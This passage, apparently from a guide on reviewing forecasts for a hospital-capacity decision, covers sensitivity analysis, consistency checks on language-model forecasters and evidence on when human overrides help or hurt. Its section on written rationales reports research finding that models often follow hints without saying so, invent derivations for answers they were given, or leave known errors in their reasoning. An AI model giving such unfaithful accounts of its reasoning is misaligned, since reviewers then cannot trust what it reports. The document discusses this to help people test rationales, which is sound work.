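An increase from 2% to 3% sounds small, so the reviewer should ask how uncertain the 2% is. If it comes from 500 infected people, ten of whom needed a bed, the exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 3.6%, which includes the 3% at which the decision would change.

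The estimate could also be biased. Suppose infections double every week and patients need a bed a week after infection. Half of the people infected so far would have caught the disease in the past week, too recently to be seriously ill yet. An observed 2% would then mean that 4% will eventually need a bed, or 800 people out of 20,000. Missed cases have the opposite effect, because if testing finds only half of all infections, 2% of confirmed cases is 1% of everyone infected. An epidemiologist can help most by finding out which of these errors is larger, and whether the 20,000 are confirmed cases or all infections.

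### Assumptions that fail together

Flip points can be falsely reassuring because each one reflects a change in only one assumption. The region needs 500 beds if 25,000 people are infected and 2% of them need a bed, or if 20,000 are infected and 2.5% need one. If 25,000 are infected and 2.5% need a bed, the region needs 625 and runs out.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues show in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019) how much an analyst can miss by changing one input at a time. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. If the possible combinations of three inputs form a cube, an analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. All the points tested lie within a sphere that touches the cube's faces and fills about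 half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. Many of the corners may be very unlikely despite the volume they occupy, but an analyst who never examines them can't know that. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that 42% failed to explore the inputs properly.

The remedy is to vary all the inputs at once. In the hospital case, the analyst could use a spreadsheet to draw the number infected at random from 10,000 to 30,000 and the share needing a bed from 1% to 3%, multiply the two, and repeat this thousands of times. Changing either input alone never produces a need for more than 600 beds, but when both vary independently, with all values in each range equally likely, the need exceeds 600 in about 14% of draws.

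That figure depends heavily on whether the inputs move together. If people have less immunity than planners think, more will catch the infection and more of those who do will become seriously ill. In the extreme case, where the inputs rise in lockstep, the chance of a shortage is about 28%, well above the 16.7% threshold for opening the hospital. But if the main uncertainty is how many mild cases testing has missed, then the more people are infected, the smaller the share who need a bed, and a shortage becomes much less likely. Planners can't tell from the spreadsheet which of these is true, so someone who understands the disease has to judge.

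The same method shows which input is most worth investigating. A common measure is

*S* = *V*[*E*(*y* | *x*)] / *V*(*y*)

where *y* is the output, *x* is one input, *E* is an average and *V* is a variance. If the inputs are independent, *S* is the fraction by which the variance of the output would fall, on average, if someone learned the true value of *x*. Suppose better testing narrows the number infected to between 15,000 and 25,000. The share needing a bed then has an *S* of 79% and the number infected one of 20%, so the authority should study severity next.

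Saltelli and colleagues warn that such an analysis explores only the assumptions the analyst chose to vary. If the planners took it for granted that a neighbouring region would accept 100 patients, ten thousand draws won't show what happens if it refuses.

### Choosing signposts

According to Dewar and colleagues, the main difficulty with signposts is making them unambiguous and hard to fake. "Severity appears to be rising" is a poor signpost because people can argue about it for weeks. "At least 13 of the 500 people we are following need a bed within two weeks of infection" is much better. The authority should also decide in advance who will check the signpost and what to do if it appears.

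A signpost has to appear early enough to be useful. If the number of patients doubles every week and the temporary hospital takes two weeks to open, a signpost at 600 patients comes two weeks too late. It would have to be at 150, but some waves that reach 150 will stop at 200, and the hospital will not be needed.

Small samples also cause false alarms and missed warnings. If the true share needing a bed is 2%, the signpost of 13 or more people out of 500 will still appear by chance about one time in five. If the true share is 3%, the signpost will fail to appear about one time in four. Following 2,000 people and setting the signpost at 50 would bring both error rates below 10%, though recruiting that many might take too long in a new outbreak.

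### Consistency tests for language models

A reviewer can test a language-model forecaster without waiting for the outcome, by asking related questions and comparing the answers. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%. If a system gives a 10% chance of a surge and a 78% chance of no surge, the second answer implies a 22% chance of a surge. The threshold of 16.7% lies between 10% and 22%, so the decision would depend on how the official phrased the question.

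The reviewer should ask each question in a separate session. As *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out, a system that sees both questions can make its answers match, but nothing forces answers from separate sessions to agree. Telling the Future wrote in August 2026 that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, but do not always apply this across sessions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on questions from ForecastBench. Its probabilities for an event and its negation missed adding up to 100% by a root mean square of about 22 percentage points, with about 28 for market questions and 13 for dataset questions. GPT-5.1 was no longer a leading model by then, so newer systems may be more consistent.

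Rewording a question should not change the answer if the meaning stays the same. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) counted a pair of answers as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, failed on 53% to 56% of reworded pairs and 52% to 58% of pairs that combined a question with its negation.

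Irrelevant remarks in a prompt can also make a model's answers less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events concerning a share's return the next day. They measured inconsistency as the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the answers. For example, if a model gives an event 10% and its negation 80%, a gambler can buy bets that pay $1 on each for 90 cents in total and always collect $1. Some remarks raised this profit about tenfold for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model. One of the most disruptive was a comment that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. An official should therefore keep their own hunch out of the prompt.

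Changing a premise should move the forecast in the right direction. If the reviewer tells the system that cases are doubling every five days rather than every ten, the chance of a surge should rise. Conditional forecasts can be tested more exactly, because an overall probability has to lie between the probabilities for each possible condition. Suppose a system puts the chance of a surge at 10% overall, but at 18% if schools close and 25% if they stay open. These forecasts can't all be right. If the two conditional forecasts are sound, the overall chance is at least 18%.

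Passing such tests is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a system that always answers 50% passes the tests for negation and rewording. More consistent models tend to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models. But the correlation depends on which test the reviewer uses. In the 2024 study, consistency on one test of conditional probabilities correlated with accuracy at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

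An official faced with conflicting answers of 10% and 22% should look for the cause of the difference, as with runs that disagree, rather than choosing a number in between. Yuan and colleagues found that adjusting GPT-5.1's forecasts by the smallest amount that made them consistent improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. They then trained a small model to reconcile the forecasts by reading the reasoning behind each one, which improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%. People are often inconsistent too, so an official who plans to override a forecast should try the negation test on their own estimate.

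### What a written rationale can show

A rationale is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often test this by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the model mentions it. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), work from 2023 and 2025 found that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, adds that models given an answer often invent a derivation for it, and sometimes correct a mistake internally but leave it in the written reasoning.

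Other results are more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites 2025 work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when a model could not solve the task without it. An earlier study described in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were substantially more faithful than others, but it tested only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions. The effect of model size is unclear, since *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports evidence of less faithful reasoning in larger models and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports the opposite. Most of this research used questions with known answers, so the findings may not fully apply to forecasts.

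A reviewer can test a rationale. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing the factor presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the rationale for a 10% forecast is slow growth in cases, the reviewer can supply the same data but with fast growth. If the forecast stays at 10%, it did not depend on growth in the way the rationale implied. Researchers with more access to the model also remove the reasoning, insert errors into it or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning.

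A good rationale gives the reviewer claims to check, such as whether there were ten outbreaks and whether anyone has left out the nurses. The results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that rationales contain useful information even if they are not fully faithful. But a persuasive rationale is a reason to trust the number more only after someone has checked its claims. Even then, something the rationale doesn't mention may have influenced the number.

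### The premortem

A group can run a premortem on its own decision, imagining that the decision has already failed. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in 2007. In the hospital case, the official might ask colleagues to imagine that three months have passed, the temporary hospital never opened and patients are lying in corridors. Each person writes down possible reasons for the failure before the group discusses them, so that the most senior person's theory doesn't crowd out the rest. The group should then imagine the opposite failure, in which the hospital opened and stood empty. Otherwise the exercise will push every decision towards caution.

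The evidence for premortems is thin. In experiments by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), people gave fuller explanations for an outcome when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. The experiments don't show that the explanations were correct. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence helps people who were overconfident, but it could lead others to abandon a sound plan.

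A premortem is more useful for finding assumptions than for changing a probability. If a colleague writes in one that half the nurses were ill, the reviewer can work out how many absences would bring capacity below 400 patients and ask the hospitals for daily sickness figures. A vivid story about corridors full of patients is not in itself a reason to raise the 10% probability.

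## When human overrides improve forecasts and when they harm them

After checking the data and the assumptions, the official may still believe that 10% is too low. Researchers have studied whether people should act on such beliefs for more than seventy years, and most results favour leaving the forecast unchanged. But nearly all of those results come from repeated decisions, and findings are mixed on what happens when there is little history to learn from.

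### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner on parole will reoffend. An expert can study the case and form an opinion, or a clerk can put a few facts into a formula fitted to past cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better.

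Later reviews reached the same conclusion with more data. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. Formulas have the advantage of consistency, since a doctor may reach different conclusions from the same notes on different days.

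Most formulas in these studies were based on many past cases. The 10% in the hospital case also comes from a formula, but that formula is just one surge divided by ten outbreaks. The research therefore gives less support for deferring to it than to a well-tested parole table, but it doesn't suggest that the official would do better.

### The broken leg

Meehl allowed one clear exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would then override the formula. Refitting the formula would not help, because broken legs are too rare to appear in its data.

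The example is convincing because anyone can verify the broken leg, the formula doesn't include it, and its effect is nearly certain. A report that the professor looked tired would be much weaker grounds. In the hospital case, the planners expect to need 400 beds and have 600. If a fire closes 250 of them, the region has 350 beds and will run short even if the epidemic goes as expected, so the official should set the 10% aside. A feeling that "this one is different" is weaker grounds for doing so, more like the report that the professor looked tired.

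People tend to see too many exceptions to a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who are free to override a formula make more wrong corrections than right ones. This is likely even for a careful expert, because real exceptions are rare. Suppose 5 cases in 100 contain a decisive fact that the formula omits, and the expert spots all five but also sees an exception in 20% of the other 95. Then 19 of the expert's 24 overrides will have no real basis.

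### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Some experts recognise trouble before they can explain how. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. Both thought an intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies can meet both conditions, because infected babies show recurring signs and tests soon confirm the infection. People who pick shares or forecast politics years ahead don't meet them. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel just as sure of an intuition when both conditions are missing.

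Hurricane forecasters come close to meeting these conditions, since they can check hundreds of forecasts every season. This may partly explain why they could improve on models' forecasts of storm intensity. The health official meets neither condition well. A new infection may not give the same early signs as older ones, and the official will see only one outcome, months later.

An expert's judgment can still be reliable on one part of a problem. A ward doctor sees patients go home every day, so they get good feedback on how long patients stay, but they get none on how regional epidemics develop. The official should take the doctor's length-of-stay estimate seriously and give much less weight to their hunch about a surge.

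### What planners do to sales forecasts

Much of the field evidence comes from companies that forecast demand for their products. A program produces a sales forecast for each product, and a planner reviews it and may change it. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) covers more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain. Planners at a food company changed 91% of their forecasts. Planners at a retailer, who had more than 26,000 forecasts to review each week, changed about 8%.

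At the three companies other than the retailer, planners' changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Making only the downward changes would have reduced it by more than 20 points. More than a third of the upward changes raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

Large changes helped more than small ones. Planners who make a large change risk embarrassment, so they usually have a good reason for it. They seemed to make many small changes mainly to show that they were doing their job. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) analyzed the same companies more fully in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* and found that small changes often made forecasts worse.

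Upward changes by the retailer's planners raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand, rather than predicting sales, and calling the result a forecast. An official can easily make the same mistake by raising a probability from 10% to 20% "to be on the safe side". The decision threshold of 16.7% already allows for a surge costing six times as much as the hospital, so adding a safety margin to the probability counts that cost twice.

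Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes to the algorithm's forecasts typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, while downward changes typically helped, especially when they were large. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

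People don't always use good information well. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* describes two experiments in which forecasters received a baseline forecast and the average rise in sales during past promotions, along with other facts and comments about the promotion. They misread the extra material, and it distracted them from the average. The hospital official is in a similar position, with a base rate of one in ten and a stack of reports from doctors, journalists and other countries.

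A change can also go in the right direction and still do harm. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, measure this with a simple ratio:

*β* = (expert's forecast − model's forecast) / (outcome − model's forecast)

A value of 1 is a perfect correction, and a negative value means the change went the wrong way. Any value between 0 and 2 improves the forecast. If a model predicts 340 admissions and 360 arrive, an expert who raised the forecast to 350 has a *β* of 0.5 and halved the error. An expert who raised it to 390 has a *β* of 2.5. This expert was right that the model's forecast was too low but increased the error from 20 to 30.

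The advantage of downward changes arose because people in those companies hoped for high sales, so it probably doesn't carry over to epidemics. Health officials may worry more about being blamed for a shortage than about an empty hospital. If so, their upward changes deserve suspicion for a different reason. In either setting, a change in the direction the organisation prefers is worth a second look.

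### Two experiments at spare-parts chains

Companies value accuracy mainly because their decisions depend on it, and two field experiments measured profit directly. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), a car parts retailer used a data-driven tool that recommended removing slow-selling products from particular stores. Its merchants, the staff who manage the product range, could override the tool and keep a product. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the tool in a random 15% of the affected stores and the merchant in the others.

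The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised profit for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. Overrides probably help with growing products because past sales understate future sales, and merchants may know why a product is growing. When a product is declining, merchants may be reluctant to let it go. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests letting merchants choose which products to carry and having the algorithm allocate them to stores.

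Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested a different arrangement at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could change the demand forecast but an algorithm still used it to manage the stock. This time, human involvement raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation.

The contrast suggests that people do better when they correct an input and leave the rest of the calculation alone, but the two experiments also differed in other ways, so they don't prove this. In the hospital case, correcting an input would mean revising the 10% and then comparing it with the threshold as before, instead of opening the hospital because it feels right.

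Kesavan and colleagues also show why a person with real private information can still make forecasts worse. Let *ε* be the model's error (forecast minus outcome) and *η* the change that the person makes. The variance of the final error is

*V*(*ε* + *η*) = *V*(*ε*) + *V*(*η*) + 2 Cov(*ε*, *η*)

Every change adds some variance of its own, *V*(*η*). Changes reduce the total variance only if people tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, which makes the covariance negative, and if that tendency is strong enough to outweigh *V*(*η*). The merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance, but their tendency to go in the right direction removed about 4,130, for a net fall of 1,768.

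Suppose an official's changes to a model's forecasts are typically as large as the model's errors and have a correlation of −0.2 with them. The negative correlation means the official knows something about the errors, but the changes still raise the variance of the error by 60%. If the changes were only a fifth as large, they would reduce it by 4%. Having information the model lacks is therefore not enough to justify an override, because too large a change can still make the forecasts worse.

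About 97% of the total profit gain came from the fifth of products with the highest margins, while the merchants' changes reduced profit on some low-margin products. Merchants probably took more care where more money was at stake. That is mildly encouraging for the health authority, which can give its one decision as much attention as it needs.

### Judges who override risk scores

In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence if released on bail, and a judge may overrule its recommendation. It is hard to tell which is right, because when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. In their 2023 working paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical methods to deal with these missing outcomes.

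One study found that 90% of the judges it examined did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and appeared to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events.

An average result therefore doesn't rule out that a particular official is good at overriding. But the researchers could identify the better judges only because each had decided many cases, and the health official has no such record. Thinking they have good reasons to override doesn't show that the official is good at it, since the judges whose overrides were no better than random presumably thought they had good reasons too.

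Outcomes can also be missing in the hospital case, because an early warning may prevent the surge. The official then can't tell whether the override was a mistake.

### Do people help when data are scarce?

Two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether human involvement improves forecasts, the question that matters most for unprecedented decisions. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment that counts against human involvement. It covered 1,888 products that a consumer-goods company sold through a large Chinese online retailer. A machine-learning system forecast demand for each product in six steps. The researchers randomly assigned 873 products to a group with no human changes, 746 to a group in which experts could intervene at two steps, and 269 to a group in which they could intervene at all six. The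 15 experts each had more than four years of experience.

The study treats a product as uncertain if the company launched it less than six months earlier. These are the average errors, where lower is better. The two horizons use different measures of error, so the comparison that matters is across each row:

| | No human changes | Changes at two steps | Changes at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
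| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

For established products at the longer horizon, full human involvement halved the error. Revilla and colleagues conclude that people help most there and least with new products at short horizons. But the table shows that full involvement more than doubled the error for new products at both horizons, not only the short one. Intervening at only two steps made no statistically clear difference for new products.

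The result for new products has two weaknesses. About 27% of all the products were new, so the group with full involvement probably included only about 70 new products. The analysis also uses only the last week of a 50-week trial. The trial ended in April 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted normal shopping, so a different week might have given a different result.

Choi, Forker and colleagues (2022) present evidence on the other side in *Human in the Loop*, a study of another seller of car parts. The company supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average store has room for about 25,000. A model recommends which parts each store should stock, and managers can overrule it. According to the researchers' summary in FM magazine (*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, January 2024), managers overrode the model in about 48% of decisions in one product category.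 In 38% of decisions they overrode it when they probably should not have, and in about 10% they left it alone when they could have improved on it.

The researchers found that, despite this poor overall record, discretion improved decisions when the model had little history or demand was volatile. Managers were better than the model at anticipating changes in a part's chance of selling. They were also slightly more inclined to intervene in these cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise the chance from, say, 48% to about 50%.

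Some of the harm came from outside pressure. Only 7% of managers' overrides of the model were downward for company-owned stores, compared with 37% for independent stores, where the resulting decisions were worse. Managers said the independent stores' owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), from the accountancy body that sponsored the research, adds that generalists made better decisions than specialists who only planned the range. It stresses that the value of human intervention depends on gathering varied information that the model can't capture.

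In a 2025 experiment at a spare-parts chain, letting merchants change the forecast cut the mean squared error for growing products from 5.98 to 2.35 but made no difference overall for established ones. Only 521 of the 17,476 products were in the growth stage.

| Study | Which products had little history | What people could change | Effect on those products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revilla and colleagues | Launched less than six months ago | Up to six steps of a sales forecast | Error doubled with full involvement |
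| Choi and colleagues | Newly introduced parts | Whether a store stocks a part | Better decisions |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Parts with growing sales | Whether a store keeps a part | Higher profit |
| Kesavan and colleagues | Parts with growing sales | The demand forecast | Lower error and higher profit |

The conflict between the studies is better explained by what people knew that the model didn't than by how each study defined uncertainty, since a product launched three months ago could count as having little history in all four. The Chinese system already received the promotion schedule and the retailer's own indications of demand for the next 13 weeks, so its experts may have had little to add about a new product. Merchants who buy car parts, by contrast, talk to suppliers and hear which new parts are becoming popular. If this explanation is right, scarce data strengthens the case for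 an override only when someone has another source of information. Otherwise, the person is guessing from the same few data points as the model, probably with less discipline.

None of these studies measured uncertainty in Knight's sense. A new shampoo has no sales history, but the company has launched hundreds of other products and knows roughly how launches go, whereas the new infection has ten doubtful precedents. The evidence favouring human judgement on new products therefore comes from people who had seen many new products before.

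### People against models during COVID-19

A study of the pandemic comes closer to the hospital case. Bosse and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead from a small group of researchers and volunteers between October 2020 and March 2021. The study team combined these forecasts and compared them with a combined forecast from the models that other teams had submitted at the time.

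People predicted cases better than the combined models did, but deaths worse. The forecasts were scored on both accuracy and well-chosen ranges, with lower scores being better. Two weeks ahead, people's score was 11% lower than the models' for cases and 26% higher for deaths. People did better on cases even though they were overconfident and gave ranges that were too narrow.

A plausible reason for the difference is that deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a model can forecast deaths largely from cases that have already occurred. Future cases depend more on how people behave and what the government does next, and a person who reads the news may know about a lockdown before it shows in any data. Hospital admissions are somewhere in between because they follow infections by a week or so. The official should therefore be slow to override a model's forecast for next week's admissions, but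 may have more to add about next month's.

The participants made their own forecasts rather than overriding existing ones. Combining many people's answers also removes much of the individual error that a single official can't avoid. By October 2020, the participants had seen more than six months of the pandemic, while the health authority has seen four weeks of its outbreak. Language-model forecasters now read the news too, which has probably reduced the human advantage.

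### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

Adding the AI improved results when people alone outperformed it, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better. People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to rely on the AI. Combining the two tended to hurt performance on tasks that required choosing between options, and worked relatively better on tasks such as writing.

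These experiments predate today's systems and mostly involved tasks with many similar cases and known answers. As AI improves, human involvement should lower accuracy on more tasks. The leading language-model forecasters already perform about as well as top human forecasters on ordinary questions, so an official who routinely revises their answers to such questions will probably make those answers less accurate.

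Nobody has measured whether the official or the model would do better alone on a new infection, and one outbreak won't show which would. But the finding that people and models together do better than people alone gives the official a reason to consider the model's 10%, even if they end up replacing it.

### When an override is justified

An official has good reason to override a forecast if they can name a fact that the model lacks, verify it, and explain how it changes the outcome. The closure of 250 beds meets this standard. So does evidence that the forecast measures something other than what the official needs to know, for instance if it counts a single day's shortage as a surge. A doctor's report that patients stay for 14 days instead of 7 comes close, but it has to be true of more than one ward. Without such a fact, an expert's judgement deserves weight only if the expert has a record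 of being right about the same kind of event, and hardly anyone has that record for an unprecedented event.

The evidence is against overriding a forecast in response to last week's figures, a vivid story or a general sense that the situation is unusual, and against changing it to add a safety margin or satisfy colleagues. Fildes and Goodwin's advice to avoid small changes applies with more force here, because an official who raises a forecast from 10% to 17% spends 10 million, while a planner who raises a sales forecast by a few per cent wastes only a little time.

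The rates in these studies don't carry over to one-off decisions. Planners' changes improved the forecasts for about half of products, and 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, but neither figure is the chance that the official is right about the hospital. Sales planners and judges work with models fitted to large numbers of cases. The model behind the 10% hospital forecast was fitted to only ten, so it deserves less deference. But the official also knows less than a planner who has watched thousands of products, and it is unclear whether novelty reduces the model's accuracy or the person's more.

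The reasons overrides succeed or fail should carry over better. Overrides help when people add relevant information and adjust the forecast in proportion to it, and they do harm when people respond to noise. Before overriding the 10%, the official should be able to write down the new fact and its source. Doubt without such a fact doesn't justify changing the forecast, though it may justify waiting for another week of data.

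## Adjusting a forecast and combining it with human judgement

Suppose a doctor tells the official about clusters of the infection in care homes, which are missing from the data feed behind the 10% forecast. The forecast should probably rise, but the official has to decide by how much, and whether to combine the result with other experts' views.

### A procedure for changing the number

1. Record your own probability, with a reason, before you look at the AI forecast.
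2. Name the fact that justifies a change, and its source.
3. Find out whether the model already has that fact, or has other data that reflect it.
4. Work out how large the change should be.
5. Check whether the new probability is on the other side of the decision threshold.

The first step is to keep the person's estimate independent of the model's. Armstrong and Collopy (1998) reviewed 47 studies in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* and argued that combining judgement with a statistical forecast works to the extent that the two are independent. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested language models rather than people in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* When the models saw a forecast from a market, crowd or statistical method before answering, their answers could improve that forecast only about half as much as when they answered without seeing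 it.

People become attached to estimates they have written down. In one experiment that Armstrong and Collopy describe, people gave their own first forecast too much weight when they revised it, even after learning how inaccurate it had been. The official should therefore treat the first estimate as a record to use later and avoid defending it.

### How far to move on the doctor's report

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that an event happens with the chance that it doesn't:

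new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a surge is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if no surge is coming. The doctor judges that such clusters are three times as likely when a surge is coming as when one is not. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. That is above the 16.7% threshold, so the authority should open the hospital.

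The official can also work backwards from the threshold. A probability of 16.7% is odds of 1 to 5, so any ratio above 1.8 changes the decision. The official only has to judge whether the ratio is above 1.8, and doesn't need to settle whether it is 3 or 4.

Only one of the ten past outbreaks had a surge, so the ratio can't be calculated from them. Somebody has to estimate how often care-home clusters appear before a surge and how often they appear without one. The second estimate is easy to forget. If clusters appear in 90% of outbreaks that lead to a surge and in 60% of those that don't, the ratio is only 1.5.

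How the report reached the official also matters. Suppose the region has 20 districts, and each has a 15% chance of clusters if a surge is coming and a 5% chance if not. The ratio for a single district with clusters is 3. But on average, three districts would have clusters before a surge, compared with one otherwise. If the official calls the other 19 districts and none has clusters, the results from all 20 are together evidence against a surge. If the districts are independent, the ratio is about 0.36 and the probability falls to 4%.

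The third step of the procedure can also reverse the decision. Suppose the developers chose the ten outbreaks partly because hospital admissions had grown at a similar rate in their early weeks. Some sick care-home residents go to hospital, so the admissions figures already reflect part of what the doctor saw. The official needs to know how much more likely the clusters are when a surge follows than when one doesn't, *among outbreaks with the same growth in admissions*. If that ratio is 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 9, a probability of 14.3%, and the hospital stays closed.

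So the decision depends on how much of the doctor's signal was already in the data. The official can ask hospitals how many of their patients came from care homes. If almost none did, the original ratio of 3 is more credible.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An official using a language-model forecaster can give it the doctor's report and ask for a new forecast. If the forecast rises from 10% to 25%, it already includes the adjustment for the report. An official who then triples the odds again counts the same report twice and ends up with even odds, or 50%.

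*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this error mathematically. In the paper's model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus the harm from using the advice badly. That harm comes from treating the advice as independent when the person and the AI have drawn on the same evidence.

Whether the advice helps depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, people gain from the advice even if they make this mistake. When it is intermediate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a much better one helps. When it is high, either the person or the AI should decide alone. This is a theoretical result, but overlap is probably high in the fourth week of an outbreak, when doctors, officials and language models all rely on the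 same few reports.

Radiologists make a similar mistake. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. An earlier abstract of that paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), reports that radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information and ignored the overlap between the two. Later work by Agarwal and Moehring (2025) suggests that people underuse AI advice more because they overrate the precision of their own information than because they distrust the AI.

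An organisation with many past cases can test whether its experts have information that the model lacks. The test in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) starts from cases that the algorithm cannot distinguish. If experts can still tell which of those cases will turn out badly, they must be using such information. A single outbreak provides too few cases for this test, but a hospital could run it on doctors' estimates of how long individual patients will stay.

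### Asking people only for what the model lacks

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking an expert how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information only the expert has, instead of the usual request for the expert's own forecast.

Suppose a model predicts 340 admissions, and a manager knows that a neighbouring region will send about 50 more patients. To give a complete forecast, the manager has to redo the model's work from the public data. If the manager's forecast of that part is typically off by 30 and the estimate of the transfers by 10, the total is typically off by about 32. A manager who says only "add 50" leaves the first part to the model and avoids that larger error.

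Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that, because people make random errors, asking them only how much their private information should change a forecast produces a more accurate result than asking them for the whole forecast. Their experiments with students and online workers support this. The advantage is larger when people are inconsistent in how they use public data, smaller when they are inconsistent in how they judge their private information, and absent when they are perfectly consistent. In a new outbreak, the effect of private information is often the hardest part to judge, so the narrower question may help less.

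In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong report that people who see an algorithm's prediction before giving their own tend to take a weighted average of the algorithm's prediction and their own guess, with the same weight every time. For example, a manager who always gives both equal weight would combine a model's forecast of 340 patients with a personal guess of 400 to get 370. The guess only adds noise if the manager has no extra information, but 370 is too low if the manager knows for certain that 60 more patients are coming than the model predicted.

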